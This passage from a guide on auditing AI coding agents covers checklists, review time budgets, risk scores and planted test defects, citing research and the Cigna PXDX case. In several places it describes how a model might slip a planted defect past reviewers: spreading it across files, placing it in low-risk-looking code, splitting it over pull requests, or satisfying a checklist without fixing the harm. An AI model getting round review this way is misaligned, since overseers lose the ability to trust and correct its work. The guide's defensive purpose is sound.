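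General warnings also failed to prevent over-reliance in the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues. Unlike a warning that "the AI often makes mistakes", the instruction to look for security problems, which worked so well for Braz and colleagues, named a kind of fault and so gave reviewers a reason to look at some lines before others. The experiments differed in too many other ways to prove that this explains the results, but it is a good reason to replace a general warning on a review form with a specific question. For the sales analysis, that question could have been "Which prices did the AI test?"

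### How checklists fail

Reviewers may fill in a checklist without doing the work behind it. The review tool that Braz and colleagues used warned people who left items unanswered, which can ensure that they complete the form but not that they do so carefully. Some participants said they had read the list only after finishing the review, or had paid no attention to it. Long lists probably make this worse, so a team should remove items that never lead to a rejection or a new question, unless they guard against a rare but severe harm.

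Requiring reviewers to cite evidence makes empty answers easier to detect. A script can confirm that each cited line exists in the submitted version, and a colleague can open the cited lines for a random sample of accepted changes. If a reviewer cites line 39 of `download.py` and that line is blank, the reviewer did not check it. Identical answers on very different changes are another warning sign.

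A reviewer may also stop looking once the list is complete. Suppose that a list covers 70% of the defects in a queue and raises the catch rate on those by 10 points. If reviewers become less alert to everything else, a fall of 23 points in the catch rate on the other 30% would cancel the gain. In general, a list that covers a share *s* of defects, gains *g* points on those and loses *h* points on the rest is worthwhile only if

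*sg* > (1 − *s*)*h*.

Item 9 in the file-serving list is meant to keep *h* small. The team can also add an item whenever a defect gets past review. The new item should describe the harm, because an item like "Check `export.py`" would prevent only a repeat of the same mistake.

The share *s* of defects that the list covers may change if a model can learn what the list contains. A team might put the list in the agent's instructions, or use reviewers' verdicts to train the next version of the model. Either could improve the code, but could also produce code that satisfies the list without avoiding the harm, as happened with simple tests in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. If *s* fell from 70% to 30%, a loss of just over 4 points on unlisted defects would cancel the 10-point gain on listed ones. None of the checklist experiments tested this, because no model in them could adapt to the list.

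Checklist items that only check whether something is present are the easiest to satisfy. For example, a function called `validate_path` would pass the item "Does the code contain a path check?" even if it rejected only names beginning with `..` and let `docs/../../marker.txt` through. An item that requires the reviewer to record the code's response to a request is harder to satisfy without fixing the fault, especially if the reviewer chooses a new request each time. The team can publish the harms it cares about, which developers and agents need to know anyway, and keep the exact test inputs out of the model's instructions and training data. The audited model should never fill in the form, because its answers would be part of its own account of the work.

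## How much time to give each flagged item

Answering a checklist with evidence takes far longer than reading an explanation. A reviewer can read the agent's note about `serve_file` in ten seconds. Finding out whether it is true could take most of an hour, as in this invented but plausible timetable:

| Step | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request and the stripped change | 3 | 3 |
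| Open the three callers and trace each file name | 12 | 15 |
| Write the six tests | 15 | 30 |
| Build an isolated copy and run both versions | 20 | 50 |
| Record the verdict and the evidence | 5 | 55 |

A reviewer with five minutes can read the change and open perhaps one caller. If they have also seen the model's note, they will probably base their verdict on it, because they don't have time to get an answer any other way. The procedure should state the time limit, because a team that allows 15 minutes for this item has decided that nobody will run a test.

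### Minimum, maximum and variable budgets

A minimum is the shortest time a reviewer must spend before accepting an item. It prevents instant approvals, but reviewers can let the time pass without checking anything. Even a short delay may help, since a forced wait of 30 seconds was one of three designs that together reduced over-reliance in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. The minimum should apply only to acceptances, because a reviewer who sees within a minute that `export.py` passes on an unchecked name has no reason to wait.

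A maximum time per item keeps one difficult item from using up a reviewer's week. But if reviewers tend to accept items they haven't finished when the time runs out, a model can get a defect through by making its change slow to check, for example by spreading it over many files. Reviewers should instead escalate unfinished items, with a list of what they have already checked. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators three minutes per question and ten per program, but everybody doing the same task had the same limit, so we can't tell from the experiment how many more errors they would have caught with more time.

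A budget that varies with risk gives more time to some items than to others. Let *p* be the chance that an item has a defect, *h* the harm if the defect gets through, and *g* the increase in the chance of catching it from one more minute of review. The next minute is best spent on the item with the highest value of

*p* × *h* × *g*.

Equal time per item is the best division if all items look equally risky and each extra minute adds less than the one before. Either condition can fail. Reviewers often know that a change to file access could do more harm than a change to a button. Early minutes can also add very little, since a reviewer who spends ten minutes building an isolated copy learns nothing until it runs.

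### Dividing 125 hours among 400 items

Suppose a team has 400 flagged items a week and 125 hours (7,500 minutes) to review them. Splitting the time equally gives each item 18.75 minutes, enough to trace the callers of `serve_file` but not to run the tests. Alternatively, the reviewers could screen every item for five minutes, which takes 2,000 minutes. They could then use the remaining 5,500 to spend 55 minutes on each of the 100 most worrying items, and accept the other 300.

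Let *s* be the share of defective items that the screen passes on, *L* the catch rate of the long review on those items, and *U* the catch rate of the uniform 18.75-minute review. Screening catches more defects only if

*s* × *L* > *U*.

With a uniform catch rate of 50%, the screen has to be rather good:

| Catch rate of the long review | Share of defective items the screen must pass on |
|---|---|
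| 60% | more than 83% |
| 70% | more than 71% |
| 80% | more than 63% |
| 90% | more than 56% |

Picking 100 of the 400 items at random would pass on only 25%. If the long review catches 70%, the screen has to do nearly three times as well as chance in five minutes per item.

The larger benefit may be fewer false alarms. Suppose that 20 of the 400 items have defects, and that reviewers reject about 26% of the sound items they review, however long they take. The uniform review catches 10 defects and raises about 100 false alarms. Now suppose a screen sends 15 defective items and 85 sound ones to a long review, which catches 70% of those defects. The long review catches 10.5 defects on average, barely more than the uniform review, but it raises only about 22 false alarms.

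Screening is riskier when a model may be trying to mislead its reviewers. The model can avoid the long review by making a planted defect look unremarkable in the five-minute screen, so *s* could be much lower for planted defects than for honest mistakes. The screen should use the stripped copy. The team can also give ten of the 100 long reviews to items chosen at random from the 300 that the screen would have cleared. If five of those 300 have defects, as in the example, these reviews would find about six in a year. Finding many more than that would show that the screen was failing.

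### How fast people can read code

Research on code inspection gives a rough idea of how much a reviewer can cover. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers using the Personal Software Process, in which they review their own work and record the results. Faster reviews removed a smaller share of the defects, even after controlling for developers' ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, reviews found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs.

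At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer covers about 17 lines in five minutes, 62 in 18.75 minutes and 183 in 55 minutes. The whole team covers 25,000 lines a week. These estimates are generous for an audit, because the developers were reviewing code they had written and already understood. They also chose their own speed, so an unmeasured difference between slow and fast reviews could explain part of the result.

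A study run by a vendor of code review software supports similar advice, but with weaker evidence. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that the number of defects found per line fell sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines. In notes on what appears to be the same study, the developer Mike Conley adds that when reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

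Review speed and defect density are both calculated from the number of lines, so they are linked whatever the reviewers do. A reviewer who finds two defects in half an hour in a 100-line change is working at 200 lines an hour and finding 20 defects per thousand lines. Another who finds two defects in the same time in a 300-line change is working at 600 lines an hour and finding fewer than seven per thousand. The second reviewer may have missed more, or the code may have had fewer defects per line. Kemerer and Paulk's result is firmer because it concerns the share of defects removed.

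Equal time per item suits few changes in a real queue. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research that put the median pull request at 20 changed lines and the average at under 500. At 200 lines an hour, a 20-line change takes six minutes to review and a 500-line change takes two and a half hours, eight times the equal share. If the time per item is fixed, a model can therefore easily hide a defect by writing more code.

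A time budget based on line count can also be far too short. The agent's change to `serve_file` touches about five lines, so the 200-line rule would allow less than two minutes to review it. The budget should cover all the code the reviewer has to read, including the callers.

### When more time does not help

Extra time helps only if the reviewer has a use for it. Di Biase and colleagues gave 28 developers no time limit, and each change set contained three planted defects. The developers still finished in about 14 minutes on average, evidently stopping when they believed they were done, and only one of them found the third defect.

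Reviewers can also miss faults because they lack the relevant knowledge. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness and Code*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues tried out their tasks on 20 computer science students. Three of the code changes mishandled hexadecimal and octal numbers (base 16 and base 8), and none of the students found any of these faults. Another half hour might not have changed that, but a colleague who knew the notation could have helped in minutes.

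People can spend extra time looking for support for an answer they have already seen, as seems to have happened in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Reviewers who get more time should therefore also get a specific task, such as running the tests on the old version.

### Showing reviewers a risk score

Yu and colleagues tested whether information about a change's history helps reviewers direct their attention. Their tool, Gherald, scores the risk from the author of a change and from the files and functions it touches. The author's score is

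1 − (*E* + *A* + *F*) / 3,

where *E* is the author's experience on the project, *A* their recent activity and *F* their familiarity with the changed files, all relative to other authors. The score for a file or function is

log(*C* + 2) × (*B* + 1) / (*C* − *B* + 1),

where *C* counts its past changes and *B* its past bugs, with older ones counting less. A file with *C* = 4 and *B* = 3 scores four times as high as one with *C* = 4 and *B* = 1. Gherald averages these scores over the change and compares the result with the highest one from the previous six months.

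The analysis included 48 people, who each ranked three small Java changes by risk and then reviewed them for defects. The 26 who had Gherald found an average of 30% of the known defects, compared with 12% for the 22 who did not (*p* = .03). Half of the people with Gherald found at least one defect, compared with five of the 22 without it. Those with Gherald also found more defects per hour, but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

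The result is encouraging but fragile. Yu and colleagues calculated that they needed 106 participants, but only 90 completed the experiment. The researchers then excluded 42 of those 90 for reasons such as skipping tasks, taking an unusually short or long time, or reporting no defects without opening the code. Excluding people after the fact can unbalance the groups. The researchers also tested only for an improvement (a one-sided test) and did not analyse false alarms.

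If one agent wrote every item in the queue, the parts of the score based on the author's experience and recent activity don't help an audit, because they are the same for every item. Only the code's history distinguishes the items. That history predicts honest mistakes, but a model that planted a defect could put it in a file whose history suggests low risk. The score is therefore a good reason to spend more time on high-scoring items but a poor reason to spend less on the rest.

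A team should also test an automatic predictor before letting it do all the screening. Before building Gherald, Yu and colleagues tried JITLine, a leading system for predicting which changes will cause bugs, on two software projects. It flagged only 17% of the defective changes in one and 12% in the other. (The paper's introduction calls these figures precision, but its table lists them as recall, which fits the other numbers.) With *s* at 17%, even a perfect long review would catch fewer defects than a uniform review that catches half. A lower threshold would flag more of the defective changes, but also more sound ones.

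### Splitting large changes

Large changes often mix several tasks, and separating them seems likely to make better use of a reviewer's time. Di Biase and colleagues tested this by having professional developers and students review about 100 changed lines in a small Java game. The changes gave one of the player's enemies new behaviour and reorganised some code that all the enemies shared. Half of the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received a separate pull request for each.

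| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (*p* = .03), and there were just seven false alarms in total. In one, a person reviewing the combined change complained that only one class used a certain function, when other classes used it too. Splitting made no clear difference to how many faults people found or how well they understood the reasons for the change. But a change of 100 lines is not very large, and splitting might matter more for one of 1,000.

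In an audit, a script or a trusted model should split the change, rather than the agent that wrote it, and the same reviewer should see all the parts before accepting any of them. Otherwise, an agent could delete the path check in one pull request and put the code in `export.py` that passes on a user's file name in another. Each would look harmless to a reviewer who saw only that one.

### Approvals in 1.2 seconds

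A human reviewer can sign off on every item in a queue while barely looking at any of them. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system at the US health insurer Cigna that compares the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pairing was not on an approved list, the claim went to a company doctor to sign the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 in ten seconds. The company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

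An average of 1.2 seconds per claim allows for only a few careful reviews. If 2% of the claims had each received one minute, no time would have been left for the other 98%.

Cigna told ProPublica that this reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna said that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays 94% of these claims automatically, and that doctors review the claims whose codes do not match. It added that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims and that the software only matches codes and does not use artificial intelligence. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed by both sides in a lawsuit over the system, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not provide another. It said that doctors could approve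 a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), treated the figure as an allegation and did not decide whether it was true. It found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PXDX. Courthouse News reported that the judge let parts of the case proceed because Cigna's terms required a human doctor to judge whether care was necessary. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reported that the plaintiffs asked at the end of October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million members.

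PXDX was a matching rule, not a language model, and the doctors were signing rejections, whereas an auditor who signs quickly is more likely to let something through. But in both cases a machine proposes the verdict and a person confirms it. If the person only rechecks whether two codes match, a few seconds may be enough, but then the person adds almost nothing to the software. A team should decide what its reviewers are supposed to find that the automatic check cannot, and give them time to find it.

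Whatever effect the scorecards had at Cigna, a team that ranks reviewers by how many items they clear rewards them for accepting the model's account, since that is the fastest way to clear an item.

### Fatigue and suspiciously fast approvals

In notes on the vendor's study, Conley advises against reviewing for more than about an hour at a time. The evidence for that limit is thin, but the limit has a large effect on staffing. On paper, four full-time people could supply 125 hours of review a week. If each person can manage three one-hour sessions a day, the same hours require nine people. A 55-minute review fits into one session. Eleven five-minute screens take just as long and are probably duller, and people tend to miss defects more often when defects are rare.

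The team can measure fatigue by putting the items in its queue in random order and checking, as defects later come to light, whether reviewers missed more of them near the end of a session. If they did, the sessions are too long. Without the random order, the comparison would mean little, because reviewers may leave the hardest items until last.

Review tools already record when someone opens an item and when they submit a verdict. If a reviewer approves the file-serving change after 40 seconds without opening any of the three callers, they did not do the check. A falling average review time over several weeks may mean that people have learned the work or that they have stopped doing it. To find out which, a second person can use the stripped copies to review a sample of the fastest approvals and a random sample of the others. If the fastest approvals contain more defects, that team can treat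 unusually fast approvals as a warning sign.

Moderately fast approvals are weaker evidence of careless review. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers accepted incorrect assertions only about 26 seconds faster on average than they rejected them, which is too small a difference to identify a careless verdict by its time alone. Slow approvals are even weaker evidence of careful review, because the recorded time can include time the reviewer spent answering email. Once reviewers know that the team checks their times, some will leave the item open for twenty minutes and then accept it. A record of which files they opened and which tests they ran is harder to fake.

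## Measuring the catch rate with planted defects

Records of opened files and completed tests show how hard reviewers worked but not how many defects they caught. Reviewers' own impressions are also unreliable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an AI agent's work that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

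A team usually learns about a missed defect only when it causes trouble, and some defects never do. The team can measure the catch rate directly by planting known defects in the normal review queue, each with a convincing explanation, and counting how many the reviewers reject. Reviewers should know that the team plants defects, but not which items contain them.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

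Suppose 2% of flagged items have defects. Someone who approves everything unread is right 98% of the time. A reviewer who catches 70% of the defects and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound items is right 94.5% of the time, so a ranking by accuracy would place the person who reads nothing above the reviewer who catches most of the defects.

The team should instead record the catch rate, the false alarm rate and the minutes per item. To measure the false alarm rate, it needs items it knows to be sound, such as changes that experts have already checked thoroughly. Organisers can also pair each planted defect with a sound twin, a similar change with a similar note but no fault. If reviewers reject the twins almost as often as the defects, they are probably recognising the organisers' style and not the faults.

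The team needs both rates to tell better judgement from a greater readiness to reject. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, measures how well people distinguish defective items from sound ones as

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve (0 for 50%, about 0.52 for 70%). If a new procedure raises the catch rate from 50% to 70% and the false alarm rate from 10% to 22%, *d*′ barely moves, from 1.28 to 1.30. Reviewers are rejecting more of everything. That may still be worth having if misses are expensive, but the team could probably get the same result by telling people to reject when in doubt.

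### Making a planted defect

1. An organiser who does not review items chooses a sound change that the agent really made.
2. They add one fault, and write down the harm it does and an input that reveals it.
3. They write a note, comments and passing tests in the agent's usual style, all supporting the faulty version.
4. A second person reproduces the fault and checks that the item has no others.
5. The item enters the queue by the normal route and goes to whichever reviewer is next.
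6. After the verdict, an organiser records the result and the time taken, then withdraws the item.

Some of the alterations used in mutation testing can grade reviewers too. A planted item for the file-serving program might have this record:

```
PLANTED ITEM 17, ROUND 3 (sealed)
Change:       startswith(BASE + os.sep) becomes startswith(BASE)
Agent's note: "os.sep is redundant because BASE is already
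              a full path"
Harm:         visitors can read files in /srv/public-old
Revealed by:  a request for ../public-old/a.txt
Difficulty:   hard
Verdict:      accept, 11 minutes
Withdrawn:    14:20, confirmed by a second organiser
```

If a reviewer rejects an item with a planted defect because of a badly chosen variable name, the rejection counts towards the catch rate but doesn't show that the reviewer understood the danger the defect posed. The team should also record in how many rejections the reviewer named the planted defect.

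The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, has run a similar programme since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division prepares mock cases with invented names, police packaging and the usual wording of requests. By the end of 2018, the division had submitted 973 samples, of which analysts had completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. The secrecy probably matters, because a 1977 study cited in the paper found more errors on samples disguised as routine work than on declared tests.

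Houston's firearms results also show why escalations need to be counted separately. In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report on 51 mock cases in which examiners judged whether bullets and cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled one out. But they called 31% of the true matches and 74% of the true non-matches inconclusive, so they ruled out only about a quarter of the non-matches. The laboratory counted technically sound inconclusive answers as satisfactory, and it had made some comparisons difficult on purpose. A code review team that counted every escalation as a success could likewise report no errors even if its reviewers decided very few cases.

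### Planting safely

A planted defect must never reach users. Organisers can keep planted items on a separate copy of the program that nobody can merge into the real one, and the release system can refuse any file whose hash is on their list. Before each release, an organiser also checks that the number of items withdrawn equals the number planted. Houston takes similar care by limiting its mock fingerprint cases to property and other non-violent crimes, because examiners search prints from those crimes in a local database and do not send them to the state or federal ones.

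The team should seal the list of planted items, with a hash and a date, before the round begins. Otherwise, an organiser could later drop an embarrassing miss by claiming the item was unfair. Someone with access to the list needs to be on call during the round in case a reviewer reports a planted defect as an attack. If the team uses reviewers' verdicts to train the model, it should remove the planted items from that data.

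Each round needs defects of varying difficulty. If reviewers catch all of them or none, the organisers cannot tell whether a new procedure is better than the old one. They can include some defects that are visible in the changed lines, some that require reading a second file, and some that appear only when the program runs. They need new defects each round, because reviewers remember the old ones and tell each other about them. Houston plants one firearms case a month, about 5% of the section's output.

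### People miss more when defects are rare

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same pattern with driving hazards, baggage X-rays and mammograms. Real screening often falls in the range where people miss the largest share of targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of breast cancers at three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America.

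Rarity mainly changes how much evidence people want before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to say that one was present, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not consistently change. The average shift may be overstated, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention drifts. It is based on 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. If this explanation is right, shorter sessions might help more than telling reviewers to be suspicious.

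It is uncertain how far any of this applies to code. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right, because most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Code reviewers rarely get such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way and counted more items as members of a category as it became rare. In a review queue, that would mean more false alarms.

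The experiments on AI advice don't settle the question either, because the AI in them was wrong far more often than one time in fifty. When defects are that rare, reviewers may well catch a smaller share of them than those experiments suggest.

Planting defects makes them more common. In a queue of 400 items with eight real defects, adding 20 planted ones raises the share of defective items from 2% to 6.7%. The catch rate is measured at this higher share, and it could fall if the planting stops.

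Planted defects may also make reviewers better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a rare letter among similar ones. When the researchers added displays that always contained a target, students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, with no clear rise in false alarms. This happened even when students weren't told which displays had been added or whether their answers were right, so a team can probably get some of the benefit without revealing its planted items.

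But the improvement depended on what the researchers planted. In one experiment, students searched for both T and O, and every extra target was the same letter. They got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, which may explain the difference. Similarly, if a team plants only path traversal faults, its reviewers may get better at finding those faults but not others.

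Planting can also increase false alarms. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had 290 people compete for prizes by sorting images of blood cells into cancerous and normal. A third of the images were test items with known answers, on which people received feedback. Among the remaining images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When cancerous cells also made up 20% of the test items, people missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. Raising their share of the test items to 50% reduced the misses but led people to mistake more normal cells for cancerous ones.

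### When a second opinion makes things worse

A team with a low catch rate might think of taking a majority vote. This helps only if the typical reviewer catches more than half of the defects. If each reviewer has a catch rate *p* and they err independently, a majority of three catches

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

A majority vote of three reviewers raises a 70% catch rate to 78% but lowers a 40% catch rate to 35%. Epping and colleagues saw majority voting lower the catch rate in earlier data on the same kind of image. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them on average, and majorities of seven missed more. Rejecting an item if any of the three reviewers rejects it would raise a 40% catch rate to 78%, but it would also raise a 5% false alarm rate to 14%.

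Asking for probabilities worked better than asking for a yes or no. Epping and colleagues used the test items to measure how far people's probabilities were off, and then corrected the rest with

ln[*f* / (1 − *f*)] = *α* ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + *β*,

where *p* is the stated probability, *f* the corrected one, and *α* and *β* the values that best fit the test items. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 1.1, for instance, 30% becomes 56%. They corrected each person's answers and then the average of nine people. In the group where the test items had the same 20% share of cancerous cells as the rest, the corrected average missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, compared with 28% for a majority of nine yes-or-no answers. False alarms stayed at around 3%.

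Correcting individuals alone raised the miss rate in that group to almost 60%. The probabilities reviewers record with their first verdicts could supply the data for such a correction, but few teams can assign nine people to one change. If planted defects are more common than real ones, the correction would also make real items look more dangerous than they are.

### Planted weapons in airport screening

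Airports have planted threats for years through threat image projection, a system that many countries require. It adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the weapon, the system immediately identifies it as fictitious. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), EU rules lead many airports to retrain screeners whose hit rate is too low, who must then pass a test before returning to work. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, though they note that performance data are classified.

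At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the projected threats. That figure may overstate their skill, because some of the images look unrealistic. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of 600 images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners could score well by learning to recognise badly placed images, which would not help them find a real gun.

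*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, while screeners at the European airport missed 12% of projected threats. The figures come from different measurements, so the gap does not show how much easier projected threats are to catch, but it is a reason to distrust a high score on planted items. In code, a fault would be obviously planted if it were in a function that the agent had no reason to touch.

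### How many planted defects a team needs

If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted defects, the measured catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could be quite different. A standard 95% interval for a share *p* of *n* items is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96. For 14 of 20, it runs from about 48% to 85%, so the team can't tell whether its reviewers miss half of the defects or one in seven. Finding 140 of 200 would narrow the interval to between 63% and 76%. Even a perfect score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate of 84%.

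Comparing two procedures takes more. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two catch rates and *m* their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each procedure needs about

[1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

planted defects. If the current procedure catches 50%, this gives:

| Catch rate of the new procedure | Planted defects needed for each procedure |
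|---|---|
| 60% | 388 |
| 70% | 93 |
| 80% | 39 |
| 90% | 20 |

A team therefore needs 186 planted defects in total to distinguish a 50% catch rate from a 70% one. At 20 a week in the queue of 400, planting them takes between nine and ten weeks. Reviewing them takes about 58 hours at 18.75 minutes an item.

Published experiments often include too few cases to detect differences reliably. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw an AI's wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who did not see the suggestion made the same error in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .09), but this is only weak evidence that the suggestion had no effect, because reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 143 consultations in each group.

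### Comparing two procedures

The team should assign items to the current and new procedures at random within each level of difficulty, so that neither gets easier defects. If reviewers or managers choose, the new procedure may get the more interesting items or the keener reviewers. The team should also fix the number of planted defects in advance. If it checks the results every week and stops when they favour the new procedure, it will sometimes adopt one that catches no more defects than the current one.

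Each reviewer should work under both procedures, because otherwise one unusually good reviewer could make a procedure look better than it is. However, a reviewer who gets used to opening every caller under the new procedure may start doing so under the old one as well, which would shrink the measured difference.

Suppose reviewers find 47 of 93 planted defects under the current procedure and 65 of 93 when they also use a checklist. The improvement is 19 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 33. If the checklist adds ten minutes per item, a 33-point improvement would easily justify the extra time, but a 6-point improvement might not.

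The team should change only one practice at a time. If it introduces a checklist, hides the agent's note and doubles the time limit in the same week, it won't know which change helped or whether one did harm. Testing five practices separately would take 930 planted defects and most of a year, so the team should start with those that use the most reviewer time.

### Training reviewers on the model's mistakes

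After a few rounds, the team has a collection of defects that its reviewers missed, which it could show to reviewers as training. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a similar idea with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each review, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict with the most influential words highlighted, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 80% of the time.

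Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants did a training exercise. They examined eight of the AI's verdicts, four of them wrong, decided whether each was right, and corrected the highlighted words. After each verdict, they learned what they had got wrong. A control group judged the same eight reviews without the exercise or feedback.

| Among people who had the training | Before | After |
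|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

After the training, people were less willing to follow the AI when it was right and no better at resisting it when it was wrong. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early gave people a bad impression of it. But the changes did not differ significantly among the groups, including the one without training, so part of the decline may have come from tiredness, as sessions averaged 51 minutes.

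*Warning people about the risk of AI error* found a more encouraging result for a simple warning. Of the people who received one, 93% later reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 82% of those who received no warning. But reporting that one noticed some errors is much easier than catching a particular error.

Highlighted words give people little to check, so training on code might work better, particularly if it shows reviewers the request that exposed each fault they missed. The team can test this by training a random half of its reviewers and comparing how well the two halves catch kinds of defects that the training did not cover.

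### Defects that people would not think to plant

People can plant only the faults they can imagine, and their colleagues can probably imagine the same ones. A capable model trying to get a defect past review might choose something subtler, spread it over several changes, or write a better explanation than the organisers can. Reviewers would then probably catch a smaller share of its defects than of the planted ones.

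Planted defects are somewhat more reliable for comparing review procedures than for estimating the catch rate, since a practice that makes people read more of the program should help them find many kinds of fault. The comparison can still mislead if the same person writes the checklist and plants the defects, because the checklist will then cover exactly those defects. Different people should do the two jobs, and the organisers should take some of the defects from the agent's past mistakes, with its original notes attached.

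Real defects provide a rough check on the catch rate measured with planted ones. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of planted defects but caught only 12 of the 30 real defects the team knows about, or 40%. The planted defects are then probably too easy to catch. The true catch rate may be below 40%, because the 30 don't include real defects that reviewers missed and nobody has found yet.
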